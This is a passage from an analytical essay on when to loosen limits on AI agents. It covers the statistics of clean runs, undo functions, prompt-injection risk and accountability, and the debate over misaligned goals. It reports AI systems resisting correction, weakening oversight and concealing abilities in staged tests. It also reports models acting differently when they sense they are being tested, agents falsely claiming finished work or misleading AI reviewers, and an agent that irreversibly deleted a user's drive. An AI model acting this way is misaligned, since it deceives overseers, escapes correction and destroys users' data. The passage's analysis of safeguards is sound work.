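Better reliability weakens the case for checks and short runs, but only if somebody has measured it on the same kind of work. The more harm a failure would do, the more runs an agent should complete without one before its limits are loosened. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 71% of the time, a company needs nine runs in a row without a failure. For a 99% success rate it needs 299, and for 99.9% nearly 3,000. A company can therefore loosen limits much sooner when the agent's actions are reversible, because a lower success rate is acceptable.

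These figures assume that the runs are independent and that somebody checks each result. An airline with 10,000 claims a day could collect 3,000 runs within hours if it paid people to check them, but a traveller never could. The count should restart when the agent changes substantially. Under the certificate scheme in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a new tool or setting would invalidate the certificate, though small updates could get a faster review.

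*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* asks teams to write down in advance how they will measure an agent's advantage and what result would justify using it, because otherwise no result could prove the decision wrong. A company could do the same for each limit. For example, it could state how many clean runs would end a requirement for approval and which kind of failure would restore it.

Reliability also weakens the case for limits that protect users, but more for some limits than for others. A company could raise a spending cap as the agent's record improved. It would have little reason to remove an undo function, which adds little burden and protects against failures too rare for any test to find. Undo also has to be in place before the mistake happens. When Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition, it used a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts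 to recover the files largely failed.

A long record of good work is weak evidence of security, because an attacker looks for the unusual case in which the agent goes wrong. Limits on access could be loosened if defences withstood people free to invent new attacks, or if developers found a design in which outside text could never act as an instruction. An owner who doesn't want to wait can instead stop the agent from reading material from strangers. By the logic of Meta's Rule of Two, the agent can then safely have more access to private data.

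The need for accountability would remain even if an agent never made a mistake. Suppose an insurer's agent correctly applies the company's rules and refuses a claim. The customer may still want to know who chose those rules and how to appeal. If two people must approve a change so that both take responsibility for it, an agent can't replace one of them, however accurate it is. Requiring logs and a named responsible party hardly slows an agent down, so there is little to gain from ever lifting those requirements.

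### Would good performance reassure someone who fears misaligned goals?

Researchers who fear that AI will have dangerous goals of its own often want similar limits now. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest restricting what an agent can do, confining its knowledge to one field and letting it plan only a short way ahead. Someone who doubts that AI has goals could accept all three as protection against ordinary errors.

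They would disagree about when to lift the limits. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system could learn a goal that leads it to "behave as intended during training and safety testing" but act differently once people rely on it. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in a November 2026 lecture that "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested." He said systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, 3,000 clean test runs may show only how the agent behaves in tests.

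*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". The evidence that today's systems have the goals a takeover would require is much weaker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says studies have not shown lasting malign objectives in any leading model now in use. In staged tests, though, models have concealed their abilities, weakened oversight and resisted correction.

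An agent can look better than it is without having a hidden plan, so people who doubt that AI has goals can't entirely dismiss the problem with testing. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes agents that stopped early, claimed to have finished and wrote reports that misled other AI systems reviewing the work. Its author thinks AI is improving faster at making work look good than at making it good, especially where results are hard to check. The post attributes this to training that rewarded apparent success, and says it probably doesn't reflect "coherent misaligned goals". The evidence is mostly one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks, and the author expected the problem to shrink greatly within a year. Still, it is a reason to base an agent's record on outcomes that somebody has checked,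 and never on the agent's own reports.

For someone who doubts that AI has goals, careful checking of outcomes largely solves this problem. Bengio and colleagues think checking is not enough, because a capable system could do excellent work for years while pursuing something else. Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent could score well on all their measures of reliability and still pursue goals that conflict with the user's intent. Bengio and colleagues would rather rely on a separate AI system, trained to explain and predict but not to act. It would estimate the harm each proposed action might do and block the action if the risk was too high. This is a research plan, and it would work only if the second system were itself trustworthy.

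The two views can lead to opposite decisions under the threshold formula. Suppose an agent saves its user $20 per task, and a misaligned agent would eventually do $1 million of damage. Running it unattended pays only if the chance of that damage on any one task is below one in 50,000. A goal sceptic who thinks the chance is practically zero can lift the limits once ordinary errors are rare enough. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000, and thinks a misaligned agent would behave well until it did the damage, has no reason to lift them however many clean runs there are, even if the two agree about every test result.
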